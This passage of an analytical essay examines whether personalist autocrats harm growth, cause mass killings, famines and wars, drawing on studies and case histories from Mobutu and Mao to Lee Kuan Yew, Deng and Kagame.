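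All these comparisons look for fairly small effects using a limited number of regime changes. Doucette (2024), in *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, examines whether such studies have enough statistical power and urges caution about the size of the effects they report. When a study can detect only large effects, the ones it finds are often exaggerated by chance, so the 1 per cent penalty may be exaggerated too.

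### How personal rule might slow growth

Blattman and colleagues looked at sixteen possible causes or symptoms of the penalty, if it is real. Using Gandhi and Sumner's measure, they found that a move from institutionalised to personalist autocracy lowered private investment by about 4.5 per cent and productivity by about 1.3 per cent in the first year. Public investment hardly changed. The move also raised the chance of riots in a given year, which averaged 25 per cent, by about nine percentage points.

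On the measure based on vetoes, productivity was again lower, but private investment was not. Fewer children were in school, more young children died, and civil war was more common. Neither measure showed much difference in inflation, trade or market reforms. With this many outcomes, one or two differences would probably look statistically significant by chance. Lower productivity also can't explain why personalist regimes do worse than democracies, because productivity was about the same in both on Gandhi and Sumner's measure.

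An honest ruler would not loot the treasury, but might still face low private investment. Even a ruler with no intention of seizing anything may be unable to reassure investors, just as a kind one may be unable to get officials to report bad news.

### Zaire under Mobutu

Blattman and colleagues call Mobutu's Zaire a typical personalist dictatorship. Mobutu took power in a coup in November 1965, gave his own party a monopoly and won three elections unopposed. FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, a World Bank series, tracks income per person in 2010 dollars.

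| Period | Income at start | Income at end | Average yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobutu, 1965–1974 | $1,278 | $1,415 | +1.1% |
| Mobutu, 1974–1989 | $1,415 | $920 | −2.8% |
| Mobutu, 1989–1997 | $920 | $425 | −9.2% |
| After Mobutu, 1997–2002 | $425 | $322 | −5.4% |
| After Mobutu, 2002–2024 | $322 | $554 | +2.5% |

Income fell by two-thirds under Mobutu, and in 2024 it was still well under half its 1974 level. In late 1973 his government decided to transfer the country's businesses to Zairean citizens. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bungle in the Jungle*, his inner circle used nationalisations and public works to get rich. In 1991, badly paid soldiers mutinied and looted several cities, and income fell by more than a tenth that year and in each of the next two. Polity has no ratings for much of this period, so the version of the analysis that uses them leaves out some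 of the worst years of a notorious personalist regime.

Mobutu was only partly responsible for the decline. World prices for Zaire's commodities fell in the 1970s, and the African Economic History Network (2025) describes an economic crisis across Africa from about 1974 to 1994. But Easterly and Pennings, who compared leaders with their own region, still listed him among the clearly bad ones.

Olson's theory does not explain how Mobutu lasted so long while the country grew poorer. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2003) offers an explanation. Suppose farmers and miners would each gain 30 from removing a ruler, but neither group can do it alone. The ruler has 40 from copper and foreign aid. If one group rebels, he can pay the other all 40 to stay loyal, which is more than the 30 it would gain from his removal. Both groups expect this, so neither rebels, and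 he keeps the 40 while robbing them both. Mobutu had copper, and the United States supported him as an ally against communism.

On this account, much of the damage came from circumstances that would have let any greedy ruler do the same. Later events partly fit that view. The decline continued after Laurent Kabila overthrew Mobutu, according to a passage from Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Nations Fail* quoted by Econlib (2014). But Kabila inherited a wrecked state, and a major war began in 1998, so his record is weak evidence of how a different person would have done in Mobutu's place in 1965.

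### Bad people or bad positions

The same difficulty affects the whole comparison. Growth under a personalist regime reflects both the ruler's position and the sort of person who usually gets it, often by staging a coup or by breaking the party that was supposed to limit him. It is hard to separate their effects using growth figures.

Blattman and colleagues' estimate of the economic cost of personal rule doesn't separate the effect of the position from the effect of the kind of people who reach it. Suppose personal rule costs a country 1 per cent of its income in the first year. They would get the same estimate whether the position made any ruler do that much damage, or the position was harmless but the people who fight their way into it were bad enough to do it. Choosing the ruler carefully would achieve nothing in the first case but could remove the entire loss in the second. Their results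 changed little when they allowed for the fact that regime changes often bring a new leader. That suggests the upheaval of changing leaders isn't the cause, but it doesn't show whether the new leader's character is.

Some leaders, such as Ceaușescu, freed themselves from limits while already in office. Blattman and colleagues say that Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping have done so more recently. Comparing growth before and after such a move holds the leader constant, so a fall in growth can't be the result of a bad leader replacing a good one. However, leaders choose when to make the move, and they may make it because trouble is coming, in which case growth might have fallen anyway. The comparison also covers only leaders who wanted more power.

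Hereditary monarchs are a more useful comparison because most of them did not have to seize power. If the position alone did the damage, monarchs without effective limits should do about as badly as personalist dictators. The evidence conflicts. Knutsen cites a 2008 study by the political scientist Joseph Wright in which monarchies grew faster than personalist and military regimes. But in Knutsen's own data, which cover a much longer period, monarchies grew more slowly than single-party regimes, as personalist regimes did. Knutsen also cites his earlier work with Hanne Fjelde, which found that autocratic monarchies protect property well, even compared with democracies. The prospect of passing on the crown could explain that even if monarchs have no better character than other dictators.

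## Mass killing, famine and war

Growth figures leave out the worst things unchecked rulers have done. The Soviet economy grew quickly in the 1930s, while Stalin's police shot hundreds of thousands of people and millions of peasants starved. Judging rulers by deaths is harder than judging them by growth, partly because governments usually try to hide their killings.

### Counting the people governments killed

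The political scientist R. J. Rummel made the best-known attempt to count killings by governments. He used the word "democide" for the intentional killing of unarmed people by a government, including prisoners worked to death and deliberate famines, but not soldiers who died in battle. His total for 1900 to 1986 was about 169 million deaths. Rummel's *Statistics of Democide* concludes that "power kills; absolute power kills absolutely", a line adapted from Acton.

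A handful of rulers account for most of the total. *The 20th century’s Bloodiest “Megamurderers” according to Prof. R.J. Rummel* (2018) gives Rummel's figures for nine of them. He blamed Stalin for over 42 million deaths, Mao for nearly 38 million and Hitler for nearly 21 million, together about 60 per cent of the total. The next six, from Chiang Kai-shek to Tito, bring the share to nearly three-quarters.

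Barbara Harff, a political scientist who compiled a rival list of mass killings, objected that Rummel nearly always chose numbers close to the highest guesses. She herself first used estimates of 1.9 to 3 million deaths for Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, then lowered them after seeing a CIA population study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million.

Rummel's figure for Stalin looks much too high. Using records that became available after the Soviet Union collapsed, the historian Timothy Snyder estimated that Stalin's state deliberately killed about six million civilians, or nine million counting deaths its leaders could have foreseen.

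The count also depends on what one thinks rulers intended. Rummel originally left out the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward. In 2005 he decided that the famine was intentional and raised his figure for communist China to 73 million, which put Mao's death toll above Stalin's. Together with a higher estimate for colonial killings, this raised his world total to 262 million.

### How many autocracies commit mass killings

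Totals dominated by three men say little about how likely any other ruler is to kill on a large scale. Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat (2006), in *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings*, come closer to answering that. They collected 163 episodes of mass killing in 71 countries between 1820 and 1998 from other scholars' work. They then noted whether each country had such an episode in each decade, and divided these country-decades into four groups using Polity's rating of democracy. Adding up their results across rich and poor countries gives these shares:

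| Level of democracy | Country-decades | Share with a mass killing |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 260 | 19% |
| Second quarter | 238 | 19% |
| Third quarter | 226 | 22% |
| Highest quarter | 210 | 8% |

About four in five decades under the least democratic governments therefore passed without a recorded mass killing. But many dictatorships last longer than a decade. If the risk were 19 per cent in every decade, a regime that lasted thirty years would have a 47 per cent chance of committing at least one mass killing. The real figure would be lower if the same few regimes killed repeatedly, and higher if dictators kept some massacres from being recorded, which Easterly and colleagues think likely.

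The table doesn't fit Rummel's rule very well, since the risk is about the same in the three lower groups. Colonial conquest is part of the reason. In the nineteenth century, richer countries taking colonies committed most of the recorded massacres, and some of those countries were fairly democratic at home. In the twentieth century, more democratic countries committed fewer mass killings, and those killings had fewer victims. Limits on a ruler may do more to keep a massacre from growing than to prevent it.

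Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, examined 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997 to see which led to genocide or to "politicide", the destruction of a group because of its political opposition. Thirty-five did. After she allowed for five other risk factors, the odds of either were about 3.5 times as high in autocracies as in full or partial democracies.

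That is a large difference in odds but a modest one in probability. In a country in crisis with none of the six risk factors, the chance of genocide or politicide was about 3 per cent. Autocracy alone raised it to about 9 per cent, and all six factors together raised it to 90 per cent. The other factors included an earlier genocide, a ruling elite from an ethnic minority, and an "exclusionary" ideology, which justifies persecuting or eliminating some category of people.

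Harff calls a regime's power "a permissive condition, not a root cause" of mass violence. Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan are harsh autocracies that have not killed on a scale near that of Rummel's nine. Sri Lanka was a democracy when its death squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people in 1989 and 1990 while crushing a Marxist revolt. In her view, the largest death tolls came from attempts to remake a society according to an ideology. Her explanation gives the individual ruler more weight than Rummel's rule does, because rulers with the same power can have very different ideologies.

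Other researchers emphasise threats to the regime. In *Draining the Sea* (2004), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay studied 147 wars between 1945 and 2000. They found that governments often killed civilians as a calculated strategy against guerrillas, who are hard to catch but depend on villagers for food and shelter. In *Preventing Mass Killings* (2017), Perkoski and Chenoweth found that governments killed at least 1,000 civilians in just under half of major popular uprisings, and that this was less likely when the protesters were nonviolent. Matthew Krain disagrees with Rummel more directly in *State-Sponsored Mass Murder* (1997). He found that involvement in civil war predicted the start of genocides and politicides more consistently than the concentration of power did.

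The exact numbers in this research deserve little weight. *Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949–87* (2009) compares results from Rummel's and Harff's data and finds that the choice of dataset can change the conclusions significantly. *New Lessons Learned?* (Hazlett, 2011) re-tested Harff's model on over ten years of new data and found that it gave no usable forecast without adjustments. Harff's death tolls are also rough. She lists 5,000 to 10,000 victims for Pinochet's Chile, while the country's official commissions counted only about 3,000.

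### Elections and famine

Harff's list does not include famine. It counts 65,000 victims for China in 1959, the year of the uprising in Tibet, but none of the millions of peasants who starved. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, estimate that about seventy million people died of famine in the twentieth century, more than three-fifths of whom lived in economies without markets, such as the Soviet Union, Mao's China and North Korea.

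The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. Famines seldom threaten more than a small part of the population, so a government can usually prevent one quite cheaply by giving people food or paid work. An elected government has a strong reason to do so if newspapers report the hunger and voters can punish the government for failing to act. Sen's main example was India, where two or three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule. India has had no comparable famine since independence, despite some terrible harvests.

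The known exceptions to Sen's claim are mostly small or arguable. Some demographers think drought in the Indian state of Maharashtra caused more than 100,000 extra deaths in the early 1970s. Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 had elected governments and deadly food crises. Sudan is a more serious exception. Perhaps 250,000 people starved in the south in 1988 under an elected prime minister, though his government was fighting a civil war there and had little to fear from southern voters. Sen's claim is too strong if taken literally, but no democracy has had a famine like those under Stalin and Mao.

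Sen did not think democracy had solved hunger. He and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was high enough, compared with China's, to cause as many extra deaths about every eight years as Mao's famine did in total. Elected governments seem better at preventing sudden disasters than at ending the poverty that kills people every year without making news.

### The Great Leap Forward

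Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialise China within a few years. By then the government controlled the production and distribution of all food. It had banned private grain stores and markets, and peasants ate in communal kitchens. It also moved labour from farming into industrial projects. Local officials competed to report enormous harvests, and the government announced that China had produced 375 million tonnes of grain in 1958, when the real figure was about 200 million.

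The harvest per person then fell by about 15 per cent in 1959, and the communal kitchens ran out of food early the next year. Estimates of the deaths between 1959 and 1961 range from 16.5 million, by the demographer Ansley Coale, to 45 million, by the historian Frank Dikötter. Demographers have to estimate how many deaths went unregistered and how many people would have died anyway, so the disagreement may never be resolved.

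Meng and colleagues estimate that the countryside still had enough food after the government took its share of the 1959 harvest, with an average of about 2,300 calories per person per day. That is nearly three times the 800 or so needed to prevent mass death and more than the 1,900 needed for heavy work and healthy children. These figures use official data that the government corrected after Mao's death. An earlier estimate for the whole population is lower, at 1,820 calories, but still well above starvation level.

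Meng and colleagues found that places with more productive farming, which normally have lower death rates, had higher ones during the famine. In case officials had falsified the figures, the researchers also estimated harvests from weather and soil, and used the 1990 census to see where unusually few people born around the famine had survived.

They blame the way the government set grain quotas. Planners estimated each region's harvest in advance and set the quota to take everything beyond what the peasants needed to eat to keep working. The quota stayed the same even if the harvest was poor. In a simple example, two regions have equal populations, each person needs at least 82 kilograms of grain a year to survive, and planners mean to leave each person 190.

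| | Fertile region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest per person | 400 kg | 250 kg |
| Quota | 210 kg | 60 kg |
| Actual harvest, 30 per cent lower | 280 kg | 175 kg |
| Left to eat | 70 kg | 115 kg |

People starve in the fertile region, even though the two regions together have enough left for everyone. If the planners had known the true harvests, they could have taken the same total amount of grain and left each person 92.5 kilograms, which is enough to survive.

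Meng and colleagues estimate that this system accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths. They cite James Kung and Shuo Chen's estimate that about 16 per cent were due to the political radicalism of provincial leaders, which led them to hand over more grain. Much of the famine therefore had other causes, including the loss of farm labour and the way Mao treated criticism.

### Criticism at Lushan

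Mao complained about inflated reports in the spring of 1959, and the party reduced some of its targets. When party leaders met at Lushan that July, Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a private letter that praised the Leap's achievements but criticised its waste and exaggeration. Mao circulated the letter to the meeting and accused Peng of leading a clique against the party. Peng lost his post, and a campaign against "right opportunists" punished millions of other party members.

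The timing made this disastrous, because the government collected most of its grain around November. In 1959 it took a share about 28 per cent higher than the year before, although the harvest had fallen. Officials who reported shortages that autumn risked appearing to side with Peng. Deaths peaked in the spring of 1960, but the government did not begin a systematic response until the summer.

Relief finally came in 1961, and it worked. The government sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, bought food abroad and drew 30 million tonnes from its reserves. Those reserves would feed nearly 160 million people for a year at the ration that Meng and colleagues consider enough for heavy work, so the state had been holding a great deal of food while people starved.

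Historians disagree about how much Mao understood. Dikötter quotes him as saying in March 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Other historians reply that Mao was talking about industrial projects and meant that China should abandon half of them to finish the rest. If they are right, the remark is not evidence that he wanted peasants to die.

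Mao survived the famine politically. The government blamed the weather and corrupt local officials, and encouraged peasants to punish some of those officials. In 1962 Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, told a party conference that the disaster was mostly man-made. Mao turned on him during the Cultural Revolution a few years later, and Liu died in custody in 1969.

### Whether personalist rulers start more wars

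Rulers can also cause deaths by starting wars. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks compared how often different kinds of government started military disputes with other countries between 1946 and 1999. She grouped autocracies by whether insiders could hold the leader to account and whether their leading figures were civilians or soldiers.

Autocracies in which powerful civilian insiders could punish the leader were no more belligerent overall than democracies, but personalist rulers and military juntas were more likely to start disputes. *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* (Peceny and Butler, 2004) summarises earlier work with similar findings, in which single-party regimes were somewhat more peaceful than other autocracies and personalist ones were more prone to conflict. The disputes include threats and border clashes as well as wars, so these results show which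 regimes are readier for confrontation, but not which cause more deaths.

Weeks gives two reasons why personalist rulers are belligerent. Nobody can reliably restrain or remove them, and the people who reach such positions tend to have traits that make them readier to use force. The first reason would apply to any unchecked ruler, but the second is a selection effect. Weeks's comparison, like the growth figures, cannot separate the two. Revolutions tend to bring ambitious risk-takers to power, and in a 2015 article Jeff Colgan and Weeks argue that revolutionary governments are especially dangerous when one person comes to dominate them.

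Weeks's *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) also examines what happens to autocrats who lose wars. In one of her cases, Argentina's junta seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 and lost them to Britain about ten weeks later, and the other generals forced out its leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, within days. In another, Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990, lost the war that followed, and ruled Iraq for another twelve years. A ruler who expects to survive defeat has less reason to check whether he can win. But Galtieri's fellow officers had supported the invasion, and they removed him only after it failed.

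### Intended deaths, accepted deaths and mistakes

The deaths a ruler causes fall into three groups. He may want the victims dead. He may want something else, such as steel or territory, and accept that people will die as a result. Or he may cause deaths by mistake that he would have prevented if he had understood what was happening. How he responded when the deaths became known helps to distinguish deaths he caused by mistake from deaths he accepted.

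The Holocaust belongs in the first group. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews. Some historians, such as Lucy Dawidowicz, thought Hitler had planned this since the 1920s. Others, such as Hans Mommsen, thought it developed during the war as officials competed to carry out what they took to be his wishes. Both sides agreed that the extermination was deliberate, but they disagreed about how and when it became policy. If Mommsen was right, a ruler with Hitler's power and beliefs could bring about mass murder without planning it in detail, because ambitious officials would do much of the planning for him.

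Stalin's terror was also deliberate. His secret police recorded about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938. Moscow gave each region quotas of people to shoot, and Stalin personally approved lists with tens of thousands of names. The historian J. Arch Getty emphasised the role of local officials, many of whom asked for higher quotas. But Stalin's government granted the requests, and the mass shootings stopped when he ended the campaign in November 1938.

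The Soviet famine of 1932–33 is much more disputed. Stalin had forced peasants onto collective farms and was taking their grain to feed the cities and pay for industrial machinery. The historians R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft estimate up to 6.5 million people died. They think Stalin did not want a famine, and note that he reduced the grain quotas several times, though too little and too late. Robert Conquest, whose 1986 book *The Harvest of Sorrow* did most to popularise the idea of a deliberate famine, later told them he did not think Stalin had inflicted it on purpose. He thought Stalin could have prevented it but put other Soviet interests first. That would place these deaths in the second group.

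Other writers, including Andrea Graziosi and Anne Applebaum, think the famine became a deliberate attack on Ukraine in late 1932. The government cut off trade with villages that missed their quotas, and in January 1933 it stopped starving peasants from leaving the republic. In *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, Andrei Markevich, Natalya Naumenko and Nancy Qian found that death rates were higher in districts with more ethnic Ukrainians, even within the same province and after allowing for other differences. A simple planning mistake would not obviously produce that pattern, but the government might have punished Ukrainians for resisting collectivisation without intending to kill as many as it did.

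The Great Leap famine seems to have begun as a mistake. Mao wanted more grain and steel, and had no apparent reason to want peasants dead. But a mistake is a much less convincing explanation for the famine after the 1959 Lushan conference, because Peng Dehuai, the defense minister, had told Mao that something was wrong and Mao had punished him for it.

People sometimes claim that incompetent rulers have killed far more people than malicious ones, but whether that holds in these cases depends on how one classifies the famines. The rough totals here assume that 30 million people died in China, a quarter of them because of decisions made before Lushan, and that 6.5 million died in the Soviet famine, 3.9 million of them in Ukraine. They also include the 680,000 executions in Stalin's terror and the civilians and prisoners whom the Germans deliberately killed, about 11 million by Snyder's estimate.

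| View of the famines | Intended (millions) | Accepted as a cost (millions) | Mistakes (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both were mistakes throughout | 12 | 0 | 37 |
| Stalin accepted his, and Mao accepted the deaths after Lushan | 12 | 29 | 8 |
| The same, but Stalin meant to starve Ukraine | 16 | 25 | 8 |

The claim holds only in the first row. In the other two, most of the victims died because a ruler cared more about something else than about their lives, and fewer people died from mistakes than from malice. The table also leaves out war deaths. The war Hitler started killed perhaps another 25 to 30 million people in Europe, and he accepted those deaths for the sake of conquest. If they are included, intended and accepted deaths together at least roughly equal deaths from mistakes, even in the first row.

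### Mistakes that a ruler makes more likely

A ruler's genuine mistake may result from ignorance that the ruler caused. Suppose news of a failed harvest has to pass through four levels of officials, each with a 90 per cent chance of reporting it honestly. The ruler hears the truth about two times in three. If the ruler then punishes someone for bad news and the chance at each level falls to 50 per cent, the truth gets through only about one time in sixteen, and the ruler might not know about the next famine.

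Stalin made himself ignorant in a similar way. He had several heads of Soviet military intelligence shot in the late 1930s, which gave his officers more reason to agree with him than most governments give theirs. In June 1941 a Soviet agent in the German air ministry warned that an attack was imminent. Stalin dismissed the report as disinformation, and Germany invaded five days later. Many other governments have also misread intelligence.

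Fear is only part of the explanation. Meng and colleagues found that the grain quotas were rigid partly because the Chinese state was too weak to gather and act on news of a bad harvest quickly. A kind ruler who used the same quotas could also have left the fertile regions short of food. But in the following months, such a ruler would probably have wanted to hear about the hunger and would have released the reserves. Better advice might have saved millions of lives in 1959, but Mao punished Peng for offering it.

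## Case histories of rulers credited with governing well

People who defend strong rulers often respond to examples of massacres and famines by citing rulers who they say governed well. They nearly always name Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China, and those who look further back in history add Marcus Aurelius.

### How a list of successes misleads

Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, sorted 102 developing countries by their growth between 1960 and 2008. A country counted as a big success if its income per person grew by more than 4 per cent a year, and as a big failure if that income shrank by more than 0.5 per cent a year.

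| | Big failure | In between | Big success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies | 10 | 70 | 9 | 89 |
| Democracies | 0 | 12 | 1 | 13 |

Only nine of the 89 autocracies, or 10 per cent, were big successes. Anyone deciding whether to trust an autocrat needs this figure, but people tend to use the share of big successes that were autocracies, which was nine of the ten, or 90 per cent. That share can make it seem that fast growth takes a strong ruler.

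The two figures differ so much because 87 per cent of these countries were autocracies and only 9.8 per cent of all the countries were big successes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an autocracy succeeds is 0.90 × 0.098 / 0.87, or about 10.1 per cent. Knowing that a country is an autocracy therefore barely changes the estimated chance that it will be a big success. All ten big failures were autocracies too, so the same mistake could also persuade someone that autocracy causes ruin.

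The table includes only 13 democracies, too few to show which system is better. It also defines autocracy loosely, as an average Polity score of 7.5 or less over the whole period, so South Korea counts as an autocracy even though it has held free elections since 1987.

Easterly thinks several other habits of mind make good autocrats seem more common than they are. One is that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The New York Times published an average of about 42,000 articles on each successful autocracy and 5,700 on each failed one. China accounts for some of that gap, but the successes still received about four times as much coverage in a comparison that gives less weight to extreme cases. Far more readers could name Lee than Hamani Diori, the first president of Niger, which had one of the worst growth records in the data.

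People also give leaders credit for results they did not cause. In an experiment Easterly describes, researchers gave a small group and a large group the same kind of coordination problem and picked each group's leader at random. Group size determined how well each group did, but observers attributed the difference to leadership.

Growth figures can lead to the same error. Between 1952 and 1999, average growth under different autocrats had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points. When Easterly simulated rulers who had no effect on growth, chance alone produced a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The gap was wider in a dataset going back to 1858, with 5.7 points observed and 4.0 simulated.

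A run of good luck leads people to expect more of it. Commentators declared Chile under Pinochet a growth miracle in the late 1970s and again in the late 1980s, with a financial crisis and a severe slump in between.

As Easterly repeatedly points out, none of this proves that benevolent autocrats don't exist. People with these biases would believe in them whether or not they existed. But growth alone can't show whether a particular ruler was benevolent, so we have to look at what else the ruler did and who could have stopped it.

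### Seven reputations

The ratings in this table are rough, and historians would argue about several of them.

| Ruler | Prosperity | Deaths | Wars | Accepting limits | How unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore, 1959–90 | Very good | No mass killing | None started | Stepped down, but stayed in cabinet | Faced elections |
| Deng Xiaoping, China, from 1978 | Very good | Hundreds or more in 1989 | Invaded Vietnam | Made rules, then broke them | Needed other party elders |
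| Park Chung-hee, South Korea, 1961–79 | Very good | Executed some opponents | Sent troops to Vietnam | Abolished them | Nearly, from 1972 |
| Paul Kagame, Rwanda, since 1994 | Good | Probably tens of thousands, mostly in Congo | Repeatedly in Congo | Extended his own term | Nearly, but needs foreign aid |
| Kemal Atatürk, Turkey, 1923–38 | Fair | At least 13,000 in Dersim | None after 1923 | Closed opposition parties | Nearly, from 1926 |
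| Joseph II, Austria, 1780–90 | Mixed | Few at home | Joined Russia's war against the Ottomans | Gave way only when he was losing | Legally, but nobles ran local government |
| Marcus Aurelius, Rome, 161–180 | Poor, mainly because of plague | Executed some Christians | Mostly defensive at first | Respected the Senate, ruled until death | Nearly |

### Lee Kuan Yew and his voters

Singapore's income per person rose from about $500 in 1965 to nearly $12,000 in 1990, before adjusting for inflation. Lee Kuan Yew's government housed most of the population in decent public flats and prosecuted corruption even among its own ministers. It carried out no mass killings and started no wars.

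Lee Kuan Yew's government in Singapore was hard on its opponents. In 1963 the security services arrested more than a hundred left-wing politicians, trade unionists and others, which badly weakened the main opposition party before an election. Lee's government held one opposition member of parliament, Chia Thye Poh, for over 22 years without trial.

Lee accepted some limits on his power and removed others. His government held regular elections in which voters could punish his party. In 1984 it began giving the children of mothers with degrees priority in school admissions, because Lee feared that educated women were having too few children. The party's share of the vote fell by almost 13 percentage points in that year's election, and the government dropped the scheme. But in 1988 the Privy Council in London, then Singapore's highest court of appeal, condemned the treatment of the opposition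 politician J. B. Jeyaretnam. Parliament then restricted appeals to the Council. Lee handed over the office of prime minister to Goh Chok Tong in 1990 but stayed in the cabinet until 2011.

Luck is unlikely to explain Singapore's thirty years of fast growth under Lee Kuan Yew, but it is harder to say how much of that growth he caused. Easterly and Pennings (2017), in *Shrinking dictators*, note that growth was slower but still strong under his successor, Goh Chok Tong. Singapore may have had a great leader followed by a good one, or it may have had advantages, such as its port, that would have helped any competent government. Lee also relied heavily on others, especially his finance minister, Goh Keng Swee.

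Lee may well have wanted the best for Singaporeans, but voters, foreign investors and able colleagues also gave him reasons to govern well. His record is therefore weak evidence of how he would have governed without them.

### Deng Xiaoping and the rules he broke

Deng never held the top post in either the party or the government, but from late 1978 he was the most powerful person in China. The reforms that followed helped lift hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. Some of those reforms began without him. In 1978 farmers in the village of Xiaogang secretly divided up their collective's land, and the leader of their province tolerated such experiments. Deng publicly backed household farming in 1980, after it had begun to work. Letting other people solve problems is a merit in a ruler, and Mao had lacked it.

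Deng had himself suffered under Mao's unchecked power. Mao purged him twice, and Deng's eldest son was paralysed after falling from a window while Red Guards held him prisoner. In a speech in August 1980, Deng blamed the party's mistakes partly on concentrated power and jobs held for life. The 1982 constitution limited presidents and premiers to two terms, and the Politburo went back to discussing decisions that Mao would have made alone.

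This restoration of collective leadership was only partial. The term limits did not cover the heads of the party or the army. When Deng left the Politburo in 1987, the party secretly agreed to keep referring the most important questions to him. In May 1989, while students were occupying Tiananmen Square, he and other retired leaders decided to impose martial law over the objections of Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary. The army then killed at least several hundred people in Beijing, and perhaps a few thousand.

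Deng had also sent the army into Vietnam in February 1979, and tens of thousands of people died in a month of fighting. In 1983 he launched an anti-crime campaign in which courts had thousands of people shot, often after hurried trials.

Deng Xiaoping's rules lasted for a while. China changed its leaders peacefully in 2002 and 2012, but in 2018 Xi Jinping had the presidential term limit removed. No court could have stopped him, and Deng had already shown that a powerful enough leader could ignore the rules.

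Limits on Deng's power and Mao's earlier failure partly explain Deng's economic record. Party elders such as Chen Yun could slow him down. After the Cultural Revolution almost everyone in the leadership wanted some change, but Deng's choice of which change still mattered a great deal.

### Park Chung-hee and the threat from the north

Park Chung-hee, a general, took power in South Korea in a coup in 1961. Income per person more than tripled by 1979, when his intelligence chief shot him dead. His government gave cheap loans to firms that met export targets. Firms could not easily fake sales to foreign customers, so Park was less dependent on officials who might tell him what he wanted to hear.

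In 1963 Park narrowly won an election that the United States had pressed him to hold. He later changed the constitution to allow himself a third term, and in 1972 he imposed a new constitution that let him rule indefinitely. In 1975 his government hanged eight men less than a day after the Supreme Court upheld their sentences. A court cleared them in 2007. He also sent about 300,000 soldiers to fight in Vietnam over several years, partly in return for American money.

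Park had strong selfish reasons to industrialize South Korea. North Korea was then at least as rich as the South and had invaded it in 1950, so with a weak economy he could have lost his country and his life. He also inherited a land reform and a fast-growing school system from earlier governments. South Korea kept growing quickly after it became a democracy in 1987, so it did not need a dictator to grow by then, though it may have benefited from one earlier.

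### Paul Kagame at home and in Congo

Kagame led the rebel army that ended the Rwandan genocide in 1994. He has been the most powerful person in the country ever since, and its president since 2000. Easterly and Pennings quote The Economist's figure of 7.5 per cent average growth over ten years. Life expectancy has risen by around twenty years since 2000. But developing countries in general grew well between 2003 and 2008, as Easterly points out, and Rwanda received about $5 billion in aid from 2004 to 2008, so only part of the growth is due to Kagame. His party also owns one of the country's largest business groups, so it has the kind of stake in growth that Olson described.

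Kagame won 99 per cent of the vote in 2024, and a constitutional change in 2015 allows him to stay in office until 2034. His record abroad is much worse. Rwanda invaded its neighbour, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in 1996 and 1998. It had a serious security reason for the first invasion, because people who had carried out the genocide were raiding Rwanda from refugee camps there. But UN investigators concluded in 2010 that Rwandan troops and their allies had probably killed tens of thousands of Hutu, many of them refugees. Rwanda rejects this finding.

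The conflict continues. M23, a rebel group, captured the Congolese cities of Goma and Bukavu in 2025. In March 2026 the United States sanctioned Rwanda's army, which the U.S. Department of the Treasury said was training the rebels and fighting alongside them (*Treasury Sanctions Rwanda Officials, Condemns Blatant Violations of Washington Peace Accords*). In June, Human Rights Watch accused both forces of war crimes (Africanews, *M23 and Rwandan army committed war crimes, HRW report alleges*, 2026). That month Congo also took Rwanda to the International Court of Justice (The Straits Times, *Congo files ICJ case against Rwanda over role in conflict*, 2026).

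Congo and M23 agreed in August on a timetable for peace talks, but the conflict has killed thousands of people and displaced hundreds of thousands, according to allAfrica's *DR Congo and M23 Rebels Agree on Peace Roadmap* (2026). In October the United States extended its sanctions to Rwanda's defence ministry and accused it of deploying thousands of troops in eastern Congo, according to ABC News' *US imposes sanctions on Rwandan defense ministry over involvement in eastern Congo* (2026).

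In Xinhua's *Rwandan President Kagame urges action on root causes of eastern DR Congo* (2026), Kagame says that Rwanda did not start the conflict and that its problem has always been the FDLR, a militia with roots among the perpetrators of the genocide. His government denies backing M23, but according to ABC News, UN experts have found evidence that Rwandan troops fought alongside the rebels and directed them. The FDLR gives Rwanda a reason to worry about its border, but it does not explain why the rebels needed to capture two provincial capitals and several mining sites.

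### The best argument for a developmental autocrat

People can defend rulers like these without claiming that most autocrats are good. The economist Gary Becker, whom Easterly quotes, argued that visionary leaders can achieve more in an autocracy because no legislature, court or newspaper can block their plans. He accepted that bad autocrats do more damage for the same reason.

The argument for unchecked power is strongest where a small group profits from keeping a country poor. Landlords who control a parliament, for example, can block land reform. In Taiwan, Chiang Kai-shek's government had come from the mainland and owed local landlords little, so it could make them sell land to their tenants in the early 1950s. If such reform starts a country toward prosperity a generation sooner, it saves many children's lives, and a defender of unchecked power can reasonably ask why those lives should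 count for less than the rights of a few hundred political prisoners.

In China, Mao and Deng led the same party with enormously different results. Easterly and Pennings quote a 2004 paper by Edward Glaeser and colleagues, who saw nothing "pre-destined" about one of the best dictators for growth succeeding one of the worst. A defender of one-person rule can accept every statistic about the average autocrat and still argue that the right choice of person would have saved tens of millions of lives.

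The contrast between Mao and Deng is a good argument for caring who rules, but a weaker one for removing the limits on the ruler. The lack of limits allowed Mao to do so much harm, and Deng achieved his best results while he still had to persuade other people. A defender of unchecked rule also needs a way to recognise a Deng in advance, which would have been hard in 1958, when Deng was a senior official helping to carry out the Great Leap Forward.

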